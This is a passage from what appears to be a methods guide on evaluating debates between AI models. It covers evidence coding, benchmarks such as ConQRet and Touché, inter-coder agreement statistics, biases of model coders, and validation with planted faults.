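If debaters can cite anything online, the coder first has to find it. *ConQRet* (Dhole, Shu and Agichtein, 2024) built a test collection from ProCon.org, a site with human-written arguments for and against controversial proposals. The arguments cited 7,177 sources, but text could be extracted from only 6,514 because the rest were behind firewalls or needed special software to read. Roughly one in eleven sources was inaccessible, even though people had chosen and linked to them. A coder needs a separate category for sources that can't be opened, or a debater will look dishonest for citing a journal behind a paywall.

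ConQRet uses a language model to score two evidence metrics. Context relevance measures how relevant the retrieved documents are to the topic. This is looser than the third question, because a document can be relevant to car bans in general without bearing on the disputed point. Argument groundedness measures how much the argument is based on the documents, which is close to the second question. Neither metric measures how strong the evidence is.

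To test context relevance, Dhole and colleagues replaced some of the retrieved documents with random ones from other topics. They compared two ways of scoring with the true share of relevant documents, counting a document as relevant if ProCon.org cited it on that topic:

| Documents replaced | True share relevant | One score for the whole set | Documents judged one by one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | .505 | .924 | .548 |
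| 10% | .344 | .845 | .467 |
| 20% | .248 | .821 | .353 |
| 50% | .097 | .907 | .171 |
| 70% | .038 | .817 | .059 |

The single score was still above .8 when fewer than 4% of the documents were relevant. The scores for individual documents were slightly too high, but they fell as the actual share of relevant documents fell. A model that codes evidence should therefore judge each citation separately.

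Groundedness was harder to measure. Dhole and colleagues took expert-written arguments averaging 32 sentences and had GPT-4o replace some of the sentences with ones that contradicted the sources. Groundedness scores fell with 5 replacements and fell further with 20, but model judges could not reliably tell the levels apart when 2 and 10 replacements were included as well. Misreporting one source out of many would be an even subtler error for a debater to make.

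Scoring the evidence first seemed to help GPT-4o judge the whole argument. Its agreement with human annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was .184 when it rated only argument quality and .428 when it also scored the relevance and groundedness of each document.

### The Touché debate task

The Touché 2025 competition tested evidence use in conversation. A debate system argued with a simulated user on 100 topics, retrieving arguments from a database before each of its five turns. The organisers' annotators then marked whether each reply satisfied each of the philosopher Paul Grice's four maxims of conversation. Quality is the closest to evidence use, because it concerns whether a reply is accurate and well supported. The other three are Quantity (enough information), Relation (relevance) and Manner (clarity).

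Miyaguchi, Johnston and Potdar (2025), in *DS@GT at Touché*, entered six models, which mostly did well on relevance and badly on Quality:

| System | Relation | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' baseline | .32 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4 | .87 | .31 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | .74 | .26 |
| GPT-4.1 | .82 | .17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | .80 | .07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | .94 | .05 |
| GPT-4o | .86 | .02 |

The team's prompt may partly explain the poor scores. It required models to base their arguments strictly on the retrieved evidence but forbade explicit citations and limited replies to 60 words. Those rules would have made it hard for annotators to trace a claim to its source. The models date from 2025, and the scores are a poor guide to how well current models can use sources.

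A second part of the task tested whether models could predict the annotators' labels. On the Quality maxim, the six models' F1 scores ranged from .21 to .29. The organisers' baseline evaluator scored .38, apparently by marking every reply as satisfactory. The annotators judged that about 24% of all replies satisfied Quality, but only 15% to 18% of the replies that a model judge approved. Much of this gap may be due to the baseline debate system, whose replies always satisfied the annotators on Quality but received lower scores from the models.

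*DS@GT ARC at Touché*, the 2026 follow-up, describes an exchange in which the simulated user argued that the Earth is not flat and GPT-4.1 replied with more evidence that the Earth is a spheroid. The annotators marked the reply as failing all four maxims because it defended the user's side, but all six model judges marked it as satisfying all four. The judges may have approved the evidence without checking which side it supported, so a coder should write down the disputed point before looking at a source.

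### Losing facts over several rounds

Agents can also drop evidence as a discussion goes on. *The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured this in open-position discussions of 710 moral dilemmas and 1,044 questions from the news. GPT-5 split the background to each question into short, checkable facts, and marked a fact as critical if leaving it out could change how someone interpreted or judged the issue. Each agent received some of the facts and a starting answer of yes or no. After every round, a model listed which facts remained in the agents' responses.

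The researchers compared the facts that the agents held at the start, $H$, with the facts that they mentioned after a round, $M$:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{|H \cap M|}{|H \cup M|}$$

The numerator counts facts in both sets, and the denominator counts facts in either. The table shows retention of critical facts in the news discussions when all agents could read each other's responses. It pools the facts from all agents, so a fact counts as retained if any agent still mentions it.

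| Model | Before discussion | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.00 | .66 | .44 | .32 |
| Gemini 3 | 1.00 | .85 | .73 | .65 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 1.00 | .92 | .80 | .72 |

The share of critical facts lost by the third round ranged from about 22% to just over 72% across all settings. Most of GPT-4.1's loss came from the discussion itself. On the news questions, it lost 67.8% of critical facts after three rounds of full discussion, compared with 19.2% after three rounds without interaction.

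The facts that survived tended to be more abstract than those that disappeared. By round three, GPT-5 judged that the remaining facts would give a misleading picture of the original issue in 64.5% of the moral cases and 58.4% of the news cases, even when it could use every fact that any agent had kept.

These figures may overstate the harm. A fact counts as lost when nobody repeats it, although a reader of the whole transcript could still find it in an earlier message. Wan and colleagues also acknowledge that some loss is just good summarising. They calculate retention for individual agents too, but as written, the formula lowers an agent's score for learning from the others. An agent that starts with five facts, repeats all five and picks up five more scores 5/10.

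Debaters assigned to opposite sides have more reason to keep disagreeing, which might keep more of the facts in the discussion. Wan and colleagues found some evidence against this. When they told agents to be stubborn, the agents disagreed for longer, but the number of facts they kept changed only slightly. Mixing GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 worked better, with a critical-fact retention of .60 after three rounds, compared with .36 for a group of three GPT models.

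To use retention in a debate, an evaluator can list the critical facts in each side's opening and look for them in its final speech. The evaluator should remove facts that the opponent has refuted, because a good debater would stop using them. The measure is of little use for very short debates. In the invented debate, neither side's reply mentions a source from its own opening, so both sides would score zero, but the judge could easily look back at the openings.

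### The number of claims and their accuracy

People seem to find a large number of facts persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* randomly assigned prompts to political conversations and compared the average number of checkable claims under each prompt with participants' attitudes afterwards. Random assignment means the link between claims and attitudes can't have arisen only because easily persuaded people drew more claims out of the model. But a prompt that produces more claims may also change the model's tone or the length of its replies.

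The same study measured accuracy as the share of claims in each conversation that scored above 50 on a 100-point scale, so a claim that scores 51 counts the same as one that scores 99. The average leaves out conversations with no checkable claims, because their share would have a denominator of zero. The evidence support rate has the same problem.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* used a regression to test whether the number of claims could explain why AI persuaded people more than experts did. The regression predicted participants' final attitudes from whether the persuader was an AI and from the logarithm of the number of claims. With a logarithm, going from 5 claims to 10 has the same predicted effect as going from 10 to 20. The results were consistent with the number of claims accounting for much of AI's advantage.

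A false claim can raise either count, so a debater could win more verdicts by citing more sources even if the extra ones were worthless. An evaluator who found that the citation count predicted wins might conclude that it measures good argument, when it measures only the volume of information. Evaluators should therefore always report the citation count with the support rate and the number of sound items.

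### Padding, fabrication and selective quotation

A debater can pad its case with real, accurate sources that support no disputed claim. Suppose A had added a map of the zone, a census of car owners and three similar documents, and described each correctly. Its citation count would rise from 5 to 10 and its support rate from 60% to 80%, but it would still have only two sound items. To detect padding, the coder can delete one citation at a time and check whether any disputed claim loses support. Several articles about the same study should count as one source, since they depend on the same data.

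Fabricated sources can look convincing because their titles and authors are often plausible. The coder should search for the exact title, then for the author and publisher, and record where they searched. Finding the title doesn't prove that the evidence is real, because a debater can attribute an invented figure to a real report. If debaters may cite only sources from a fixed packet, a program can reject any others.

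Khan and colleagues counted an unmatched quotation as fake only if it was more than seven words long and shared none of the word sequences that their program compared with the story. This separates invented quotations from those with small copying errors, but small errors can matter too. If B's traffic model predicts that traffic "will not return to its old level" and a debater leaves out "not", the quotation is almost identical but means the opposite. Similarity scores are therefore useful for sorting quotations that fail an exact match, but not for deciding whether a quotation passes.

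Selective quotation is the hardest misuse of evidence to catch because the quotes are real. In the consultancies that Khan and colleagues studied, 74% of human judges' wrong verdicts involved failing to get key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. These consultants often quoted passages that seemed to support their answer and avoided those that would refute it.

If a debater leaves out an important passage, its opponent can supply it, but only if the opponent finds it. In 67% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the debater with the right answer had chosen its quotations badly. Often the story contained a passage that proved its case or disproved the other side's claim, but the debater never used it.

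The coder therefore has to look for the missing passage independently. One way is to read the text around each quotation, search the rest of the document for the strongest passage against the debater's claim, and judge whether the claim still holds. Suppose a later passage in the report behind A's traffic count showed that the count left out the two busiest streets. A's statement would still match the report's figures, but it would no longer answer B's objection.

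With a fixed packet, the coder can also list the most important passages for each side before the debate and report what share of them each debater used. Each side needs its own list because a debater can't be expected to volunteer the best evidence against itself.

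## Coding transcripts reliably with people and with models

Every count described so far depends on a coder's decisions about individual passages, such as whether B's remark about faster buses concedes anything. If two careful coders often decide differently, a gap between two models' concession rates may reflect only who coded which transcript. An evaluator therefore has to measure how much coders disagree before comparing the models.

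### From coding guide to model coder

The work starts with a written guide that defines each label. Most of its examples should be borderline, because coders rarely disagree about the clear cases. A guide for the debate about banning cars could include these replies to B:

| A's reply | Concession? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry if I was unclear. A ban does speed up the buses." | No | A apologises but keeps the claim |
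| "B raises an important question about disabled people." | No | A praises the question and accepts no claim |
| "Even if tradespeople lose some hours, cleaner air is worth more." | No, but it answers B2 | A grants the point only for the sake of argument |
| "Permits will cost tradespeople something, but they won't lose hours." | Yes, in part | A accepts the cost of permits and disputes the rest |
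| "Traffic on the surrounding streets rose for two months and was back at its old level by the end of the year." | No | B's point was that the cars end up on those streets, and A denies that they stay there |

Apologies need their own example because models often apologise without conceding. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) used scripted users to challenge the answers of 14 models and collected 32,340 replies. About a third of the replies contained an explicit apology, and 58.7% of those kept the original claim.

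A trial round usually shows where the coding guide is unclear. In *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, de Wynter and Yuan (2025) revised their guide after annotators had tried it, replacing the word "premises" with "reasons" and adding a rule for arguments that leave a premise unstated.

Next, one person splits the speeches into points, as for the flow table, and every coder works from that list. Otherwise, one coder might treat A's passage about air quality as a single point and another might treat it as two, so their labels couldn't be matched one to one. A second person should split a few speeches independently to show how much the list depends on who made it.

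The coders shouldn't know which models are debating, who won or what the experimenter expects. Lai used a program to check that the text sent to the model judge contained no debater identities, prompt conditions or similarity scores. In de Wynter and Yuan's study, the annotators learned only after they had finished that some of the debaters were AI. Debaters sometimes name themselves, so the evaluator also has to search the speeches for names.

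Two people then code the same sample independently. They can practise together first, as long as they use other transcripts. In *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts* (2026), two annotators tagged eight stories together and then scored 64 others separately. The sample has to be large if the label is rare. If 5% of passages contain a concession, a sample of 200 will include only about ten.

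The evaluator should calculate agreement before the coders discuss their differences. In *DeliChess*, for example, Zhu, Karadzhov and colleagues (2026) trained people to label chat messages from groups solving chess puzzles. The 12 trainees they selected matched the reference labels 65.4% of the time at first and 92.3% after seeing those labels. Zhu and colleagues warn against treating the second figure as independent agreement.

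After that, the coders discuss each disagreement, and a third person decides any they can't settle. They add the reason for each decision to the guide, and if a rule has changed, they recode the earlier passages it affects.

Coders can also become careless over time. Zhu and colleagues put one artificial message with known labels into each of their 107 dialogues, and the coders labelled every one correctly. Such checks catch inattention but reveal little about how well coders handle hard cases. When the researchers had 12 of the dialogues coded again, agreement was much lower on whether a message would be useful coming from an AI assistant than on whether the speaker sounded uncertain.

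The evaluator can test a model coder only once there are settled passages to compare it against. Some of these passages can be used to adjust the prompt, but the evaluator has to test it on others, which should come from different debates and not appear as examples in the guide. A new model version or a reworded prompt needs a new test.

### Cohen's kappa

Suppose two coders label 200 passages:

| | Coder 2: concession | Coder 2: no concession | Total |
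|---|---|---|---|
| Coder 1: concession | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Coder 1: no concession | 4 | 180 | 184 |
| Total | 14 | 186 | 200 |

The two coders agree on 190 of the 200 passages, a raw agreement of 0.95. Most of that agreement comes from passages that obviously contain no concession. Of the 20 passages that at least one coder marked as containing a concession, both marked only ten. Comparing their concession rates, 8% and 7%, would not reveal this disagreement.

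Cohen's kappa allows for the agreement that two coders would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement. The expected agreement, $p_e$, is what they would reach if each coder kept the same overall rate but assigned the labels at random. Both would mark a passage with probability 0.08 × 0.07 = 0.0056, and neither would with probability 0.92 × 0.93 = 0.8556. Adding these gives 0.8612, so

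$$\kappa = \frac{0.95 - 0.8612}{1 - 0.8612} \approx 0.64$$

Chance alone would give 86% agreement, and the coders got 64% of the way from there to perfect agreement, which is a kappa of 0.64. If concessions had been common, with both coders marking 95 passages and neither marking another 95, the same ten disagreements would have given a kappa of 0.90.

*LAMUS* (2026), a collection of labelled legal arguments, gives the usual scale for reading kappa, in which 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate agreement and 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial. It also gives 0.67 as a commonly accepted minimum for building a collection of labelled text. The coders above reached "substantial" agreement but missed that minimum, so a "substantial" rating doesn't by itself show that the labels are good enough.

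When a label is very rare, kappa can be close to zero even though coders hardly ever disagree. The experts in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) agreed 92.6% of the time, but their kappa was 0.067 because they labelled almost everything "correct". The study also reports PABAK, a variant of kappa that sets chance agreement at 50% when there are two labels.

PABAK can be high even when coders disagree about which passages deserve a rare label. If two coders each marked ten of 200 passages as concessions and never chose the same one, PABAK would be 0.80 and kappa −0.05. Publishing the whole two-by-two table is safer because readers can then see how often the coders agreed on the rare label.

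### Ordered grades and more than two coders

Plain kappa treats all disagreements as equally serious. In the flow table, though, a disagreement between "mentioned" and "answered" is smaller than one between "ignored" and "answered at its strongest part". Weighted kappa gives partial credit when the two codes are close. It needs an ordered scale, and "granted" doesn't fit on this one, so the evaluator should first check agreement on which points the debater granted, then apply weighted kappa to the rest.

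Cohen's kappa also assumes two coders who have both labelled every passage. Krippendorff's alpha is necessary when there are three or more coders and the evaluator wants a single figure, or when some labels are missing. A typical case is a team of five in which two people read each transcript. Alpha compares the observed disagreement, $D_o$, with the disagreement expected if all the labels were shuffled, $D_e$:

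$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Alpha has versions for unordered labels, ordered grades and numerical scores. For the 200 passages above, it is also about 0.64, so using it throughout barely changes that result.

### How coding errors distort a rare label

Kappa doesn't measure how far the final rate is from the true rate. To estimate that error, the evaluator needs the coder's sensitivity (the share of real concessions it finds) and specificity (the share of other passages it correctly leaves unmarked).

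Suppose that 5% of passages really are concessions. A coder finds 80% of them and wrongly marks 5% of the other passages:

$$0.80 \times 5\% + 0.05 \times 95\% = 4\% + 4.75\% = 8.75\%$$

The reported rate is much too high, and more than half of the reported concessions are false. The errors also make real differences between models look smaller. The same coder would report a rate of 12.5% for a model that concedes 10% of the time, so this model would seem to concede only 1.4 times as often as the first model, when it actually concedes twice as often.

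If the evaluator knows both error rates, solving the equation for the true rate gives a correction:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1} = \frac{0.0875 + 0.95 - 1}{0.80 + 0.95 - 1} = 0.05$$

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It fails if the coder makes different errors on different models. In this example, a blunt model and a polite one concede equally often, but the coder mistakes some of the polite model's courtesies for concessions:

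| | Blunt model | Polite model |
|---|---|---|
| True concession rate | 5% | 5% |
| Coder's sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| Coder's specificity | 98% | 92% |
| Observed rate | 5.9% | 11.6% |
| Corrected with the average specificity (95%) | 1.2% | 8.8% |
| Corrected with each model's own specificity | 5% | 5% |

Correcting both models with the average specificity increases the false difference between them from twofold to sevenfold. This risk is realistic because models differ in courtesy. In the study by Alnasser and colleagues, 85% of all replies validated the user, for example by apologising or praising the objection, but Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B were much less likely to do so than the other models. The evaluator should therefore estimate the error rates separately for each debater.

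Measuring the model coder's errors precisely takes a lot of human coding. If the test sample contains ten real concessions and the model coder finds eight, its sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 94%. With everything else unchanged, the corrected rate could be anywhere from 4.2% to 8.5%. Adding passages that the model coder marked as concessions would improve the estimate of how many marks are false, but would not reveal the concessions it missed. The sample has to include unmarked passages too, and the evaluator has to weight both groups by their share of the full set.

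No correction works for a coder that almost never finds the label. In a study by Zhu and colleagues, Gemini 3.5 Flash found only 0.6% of the chat messages that human coders had marked as harmful to the discussion. With sensitivity that low, the denominator in the correction formula is close to zero, so small errors in the other numbers produce absurd results.

### Model judges on whole speeches

In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht and colleagues compared how 23 models and people rated 631 opening speeches on 76 topics. Human expert debaters had given 152 of the speeches, and older automatic systems had produced the rest, some by stringing together arguments that people had written. Fifteen people had rated each speech from 1 to 5 by how much they agreed that it was a good opening speech for its side. The models received nearly the same instructions.

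In the first of two comparisons, the researchers replaced one person in a pair of raters with a model and measured agreement with weighted kappa. Some models agreed with the remaining person about as well as the replaced person had, and Qwen 2.5 72B agreed more closely.

Each model's scores were compared with the average human score for each speech using a version of Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two sets of scores put the speeches in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. GPT-4.1 did best at 0.66, while o3, a reasoning model, reached only 0.53. Combining the scores of 15 strong judges did no better than GPT-4.1 alone.

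Kappa and tau can rank judges differently. Llama 3.1 8B had a higher kappa than the much larger Llama 3.1 70B but was worse at ordering the speeches. Kappa is higher when a judge uses the scale as people do, whereas tau depends only on the order.

Strong models used the scale differently from people. Qwen 2.5 72B gave human speeches about 4 on average, as the human raters did, but it gave speeches by a system based on GPT-2 about 1.5, almost two points below the human ratings. An evaluator who relied on its ratings would rank most speeches sensibly but exaggerate the gap between good and bad debaters.

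Five of the strongest judges also rated new speeches by GPT-4.1 above those of the human experts. Nobody collected human ratings of the new speeches, so the judges may have been responding to the speeches' tidy structure.

These results are mildly encouraging for overall ratings of speeches. They give little evidence about how reliably concessions or answers can be coded, because a debater giving an opening speech has no opposing points to concede or answer.

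### Model coders on parts of a debate

de Wynter and Yuan tested the more relevant skill. They collected 51 debates, 38 between a person and a model and 13 between models. Five professional annotators picked out the arguments in each turn. They then scored, among other things, whether each argument had supporting reasons, whether those reasons were relevant, and whether the speaker had dealt with the counterarguments. GPT-4o, o3-mini, Phi-3.5 MoE and DeepSeek-R1 did the same job from the same instructions.

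The human annotators had an average weighted kappa of 0.86 on these questions. Agreement between the models and people ranged from 0.0 to about 0.6, and no model averaged above 0.3. De Wynter and Yuan call this near-chance agreement, which fits the lowest scores better than the highest. The question about counterarguments is the closest to the answer rate, and the best agreement between a model and people on it was 0.34.

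Raw agreement, which reached 81% on one question, made much of the problem hard to see. The models tended to repeat the same label, which gives high raw agreement when that label is the most common one. Automatically optimising GPT-4o's prompt helped little.

Some of the disagreement may come from the task, because the models had to find the arguments before scoring them and often decided that a passage the annotators had scored contained no argument. A fixed list of points would remove that source of error. Speakers also got full marks on the question about counterarguments whether they had answered all of them or had none to answer, so even a perfect coder could not have used it to calculate an answer rate.

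### Tests from 2026

de Wynter and Yuan kept their conclusion when they published the study in July 2026, but the four models they had tested in 2025 are now old. Tests with newer models suggest that the weakness has shrunk without going away, and that it depends heavily on the label.

Zhu and colleagues gave Gemini 3.5 Flash the human coders' guide and all 7,667 chat messages. The model's agreement with the human coders was moderate, and it matched them on all three labels for only 35.5% of messages. Zhu and colleagues concluded that the model could assist trained coders but not replace them.

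Models and people agree more when the labels are broad. In *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting* (2026), a model and one of the paper's authors labelled what each sentence was doing, such as asserting or requesting something. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.53 with 51 narrow labels and 0.88 after these were merged into five.

Breaking a judgment into small questions also seems to work, as it did in the ConQRet study of evidence. In *EduBehaviors* (2026), models judged whether simple statements about each thing a teacher said were true, and the researchers predicted the final label from those answers. Kappa was 0.756 with Claude Opus 5 as the coder, compared with 0.58 for a model asked for the label directly.

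*On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) compared GPT-OSS-120B's labels with one person's labels for what AI agents were doing at each of 56 steps. That sample is too small to draw strong conclusions about any single label.

| Study | Model coder | What it labelled | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| de Wynter and Yuan | Four models from 2024 and 2025 | Arguments in debates | 0.0 to 0.6 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Purpose, certainty and usefulness of chat messages | 0.51, 0.52 and 0.41 |
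| Alnasser and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | Whether a model kept, softened, dropped or replaced its claim | 0.52 |
| *EduBehaviors* | Claude Opus 5 | Teachers' utterances, through small statements | 0.76 |
| *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* | GPT-OSS-120B | Four kinds of agent behaviour | 0.11 to 0.43 |

The values aren't strictly comparable, because the labels differ in number and rarity. None of the 2026 studies in the table coded concessions in debates between models, so an evaluator can't reuse a kappa from any of them.

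Results from Alnasser and colleagues suggest that the choice of labels often causes disagreement between coders. Two human experts using four labels reached a kappa of only 0.54, about the same as the kappa between the model and a person. When the researchers merged "kept" with "softened" and "dropped" with "replaced", both values rose to 0.67.

Merging softened claims with kept claims would undercount concessions, because a debater who softens a claim has often conceded part of a point. It is better to keep the distinction and break it into smaller questions, such as "Does the passage accept a specific claim that the opponent made?" and "Is the debater's claim now narrower than before?" The evaluator can then see which question causes the disagreement and have people code that one if necessary.

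Overall judgments of quality remain difficult to code reliably. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026), models chose the better of two arguments, and their highest agreement with people was a kappa of 0.493. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) found that none of its models agreed more than slightly with people on whether an argument had changed someone's mind.

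### Length, order and model family

Sternlicht and colleagues list several biases that earlier researchers found in model judges, including preferences for long answers, answers in a certain position and the model's own writing. A model that labels single passages has fewer opportunities to show these biases than one that picks a winner, but it can still show them.

A coder may give a long reply a higher grade for engagement even if most of it is filler. To test for this, the evaluator can add a few sentences that don't answer the other side's point to replies with settled labels, and see whether the coder's grades rise. If they do, the coder should quote the words that answer the point and grade only the quotation. The evaluator can then compare error rates for short and long passages to see whether the change worked.

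*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* found that models gave more weight than people did to overlap in topic and to signs of credibility. A model coder could therefore be too generous to a debater who repeats the opponent's point without answering it, or who mentions an impressive institution.

A coder that reads a whole debate in order may favour the last speaker or be influenced by the labels it has just given. The remedy is to present each point with its possible replies as a separate item, in random order, and to shuffle the list of labels. If the coder has to compare two replies, it should see them in both orders, and a person should decide the cases where its answer changes.

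The effect of order can also be mistaken for a preference for AI writing. The models in de Wynter and Yuan's study picked player 2 as the winner 62% of the time, while people picked player 2 in 37% of debates. Player 2 was generally the AI, so the models may have preferred either AI writing or the second position. Swapping the player labels and judging the same debates again would help show which.

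Hiding the debaters' names won't stop a model coder from favouring a familiar style. The simplest precaution is to choose a coder from a company that has no model in the debates. Lai, for example, used a Gemini model to score debates that involved no Google model. De Wynter and Yuan coded with GPT-4o and o3-mini, which are different from the GPT-4 models that debated but come from the same company.

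When every major company has a model in the tournament, the evaluator can use model coders from at least two families. Using passages that people have coded, the evaluator can then compare each coder's errors on models from its own family with its errors on other models. Agreement between the coders is not enough to show that their coding is reliable. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* reports that model family partly explains why leading judges agree with one another, so three coders from one family may provide little more information than one.

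Rewriting all the speeches in a neutral style would hide their origin better, but the rewriting model might turn "I accept part of that" into "that may be true" and so change what the coder has to count. If an evaluator tries it, people should code a sample before and after rewriting.

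## Testing the indicators against planted faults, human ratings and debate results

Two coders can agree on every label and still be counting something that has little to do with skill in argument. To find out whether the indicators are valid, an evaluator can run three tests:

1. Plant one fault in a debate and see whether only the matching indicator falls.
2. Ask people to rate debates without seeing the counts, and see whether their ratings agree with the indicator.
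3. See whether the indicator predicts who wins on new motions better than the length of the speeches does.

### Planting one fault at a time

Three small changes to the debate about banning cars would each lower a different indicator:

| Planted fault | Justified share of concessions | Answer rate | Evidence support rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete B's sentence about shops that closed | B: no concessions either way | B: falls from 2 of 4 to 1 of 4 | B: stays at 2 of 2 |
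| Replace A's traffic count with a report that doesn't exist | A: stays at 1 of 1 | A: stays at 1 of 2 | A: falls from 3 of 5 to 2 of 5 |
| Give A a plan for the ban that already exempts disabled drivers | A: falls from 1 of 1 to 0 of 1 | A: stays at 1 of 2 | A: stays at 3 of 5 |

A's answer rate is unaffected by the fake report only because the coder assumes that a reply is true when grading it. The plan changes nothing in the transcript, but with the plan available, A could have answered B's objection, so conceding the objection now counts as a capitulation.

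Adding or removing a concession would be a worse test, because it would also change the denominator of the answer rate.

An evaluator who plants a fault by editing a transcript knows exactly what the fault is, but a later speech may still refer to a deleted passage. The evaluator can instead instruct a model to debate badly, as DebateFlow does. Those transcripts read naturally, but the model may ignore the instruction or get worse in other ways too. With either method, the coders shouldn't know which transcripts contain faults. Some transcripts should also have harmless edits of the same size, to check whether clumsy editing alone lowers the scores.

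Passing this test is a modest achievement, because noticing that a deleted answer is missing only requires following the guide. Subtler faults are more informative. For example, if the planted fault is an answer to a weaker version of the point, a careless coder would still count it as an answer to the original.

### Measures based on changes of position

*A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates* (Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) planted faults in group discussions and compared the resulting measures with human preferences and correct answers. The agents took a stance from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and before each new round they read one another's answers, explanations and confidence ratings. A discussion ended when the agents agreed or after five rounds. A model judge scored the reasoning in each message from 0 to 1, taking the earlier discussion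 into account.

Engagement is the average change of stance, weighted by the reasoning score:

$$\text{engagement} = \frac{1}{A(T-1)} \sum_{a=1}^{A} \sum_{t=2}^{T} q_a^t \, |x_a^t - x_a^{t-1}|$$

Here $A$ is the number of agents, $T$ the number of rounds, $x_a^t$ agent $a$'s stance in round $t$, and $q_a^t$ its reasoning score. An agent that moves from −2 to 0 with a reasoning score of 0.8 adds 1.6 to the sum. An agent that keeps its stance adds nothing, even if it answers every objection well.

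Despite its name, this measure is therefore closer to justified concession than to the answer rate. It differs from justified concession in that the formula counts moves away from the opponent as well as towards it, and gives credit for a well-argued change even if the abandoned stance was sound.

Responsiveness depends on whether an agent moved towards the group:

$$\Delta_a^t = 1 \text{ if } |x_a^t - \mu_{-a}^{t-1}| < |x_a^{t-1} - \mu_{-a}^{t-1}|, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

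The other agents' average stance in the previous round is $\mu_{-a}^{t-1}$. Pitre and colleagues weight these moves by reasoning score too, but they don't print the full sum, and the result depends on the denominator. If agents change stance in 4 of 20 turns and move towards the group in 3 of those 4, responsiveness before weighting is 75% when divided by stance changes and 15% when divided by all turns.

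The formula does not establish that the group caused the move. An agent might have changed its answer on reflection anyway, as GPT-4o often did in Hao and colleagues' experiment.

The other two process measures concern the group as a whole. Influence asymmetry starts from how often other agents move closer to a given agent's previous stance, again weighted by reasoning score. If $p_a$ is agent $a$'s share of all this influence, then

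$$\text{asymmetry} = 1 - \frac{-\sum_a p_a \log p_a}{\log A}$$

This is 0 when influence is evenly spread and 1 when a single agent has all of it. Balance rewards gradual agreement:

$$\text{balance} = \left(1 - \frac{C_{\max}}{C_{\text{total}} + \varepsilon}\right)\left(1 - \frac{V}{T-2}\right)$$

$C_{\text{total}}$ is the fall in the standard deviation of stances over the whole discussion, $C_{\max}$ is the largest fall in one round, and $V$ counts how often the standard deviation switches between falling and rising. The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. As printed, the formula gives the maximum score to a discussion in which nobody changes stance, because both falls are zero.

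### What happened when the agents misbehaved

To plant the faults, Pitre and colleagues prompted GPT-4o agents to misbehave in political discussions, then checked by hand that the agents' answers showed the intended behaviour. The table shows what fraction of its normal value each measure lost. "Even influence" is asymmetry reversed, so that higher is better.

| Planted fault | Engagement | Responsiveness | Even influence | Balance |
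|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents refuse to change position | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Agents ignore one another | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| One agent dominates | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| The group agrees too early | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Agents agree without evidence | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Agents flip back and forth | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.55 |

The largest number in each of the top four rows is less impressive than it looks. Engagement is the reasoning score multiplied by the change of stance, so it must fall when agents stop changing stance. It would have fallen by 1.00 if the agents had followed their instructions perfectly. Responsiveness must also fall when agents stop moving towards one another.

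The smaller numbers in those rows are better evidence, because the formulas didn't guarantee that the other measures would fall by only 0.05 to 0.34. They suggest that the four measures capture partly different things, though Pitre and colleagues give no margins of error for these figures.

In the bottom row, flipping back and forth lowered engagement by 0.58, even though it increases the amount of movement, which should raise engagement. This is probably because the model judge gave the flips low reasoning scores. The result is some evidence that the weighting works as intended, but it also means that the measure's reliability depends on the judge's.

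### Comparing indicators with blind human ratings

The human comparison covered two subjects without right answers. In the city-planning discussions, agents spoke for groups such as public agencies and private industry, using interviews with people from those groups in Miami. In the political discussions, they played US senators. For each subject, Pitre and colleagues sampled 60 pairs of discussions, and three annotators chose the better one in each pair. The annotators didn't know which models had taken part or what scores the measures had given. Agreement between the annotators, measured by kappa, was 0.73.

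The researchers then checked how often each measure favoured the discussion that most annotators preferred, leaving out ties. Guessing would give 0.50. The ranges below cover discussions among copies of a single model (GPT-4o, Qwen 2.5 14B or Gemini 1.5 Pro) and discussions among a mixture of models. The last column comes from a separate set of questions that have correct answers.

| Measure | Human agreement, city planning | Human agreement, politics | Correlation with correctness |
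|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.49–0.53 | 0.48–0.52 | 0.10–0.13 |
| Number of rounds | 0.50–0.55 | 0.49–0.52 | 0.13–0.16 |
| Consensus | 0.53–0.57 | 0.51–0.55 | 0.17–0.20 |
| Model judge | 0.58–0.63 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.35–0.39 |
| Stability of the outcome | 0.59–0.64 | 0.60–0.64 | 0.38–0.42 |
| Agents' satisfaction | 0.62–0.66 | 0.59–0.65 | 0.40–0.45 |
| Engagement | 0.61–0.68 | 0.63–0.67 | 0.46–0.50 |
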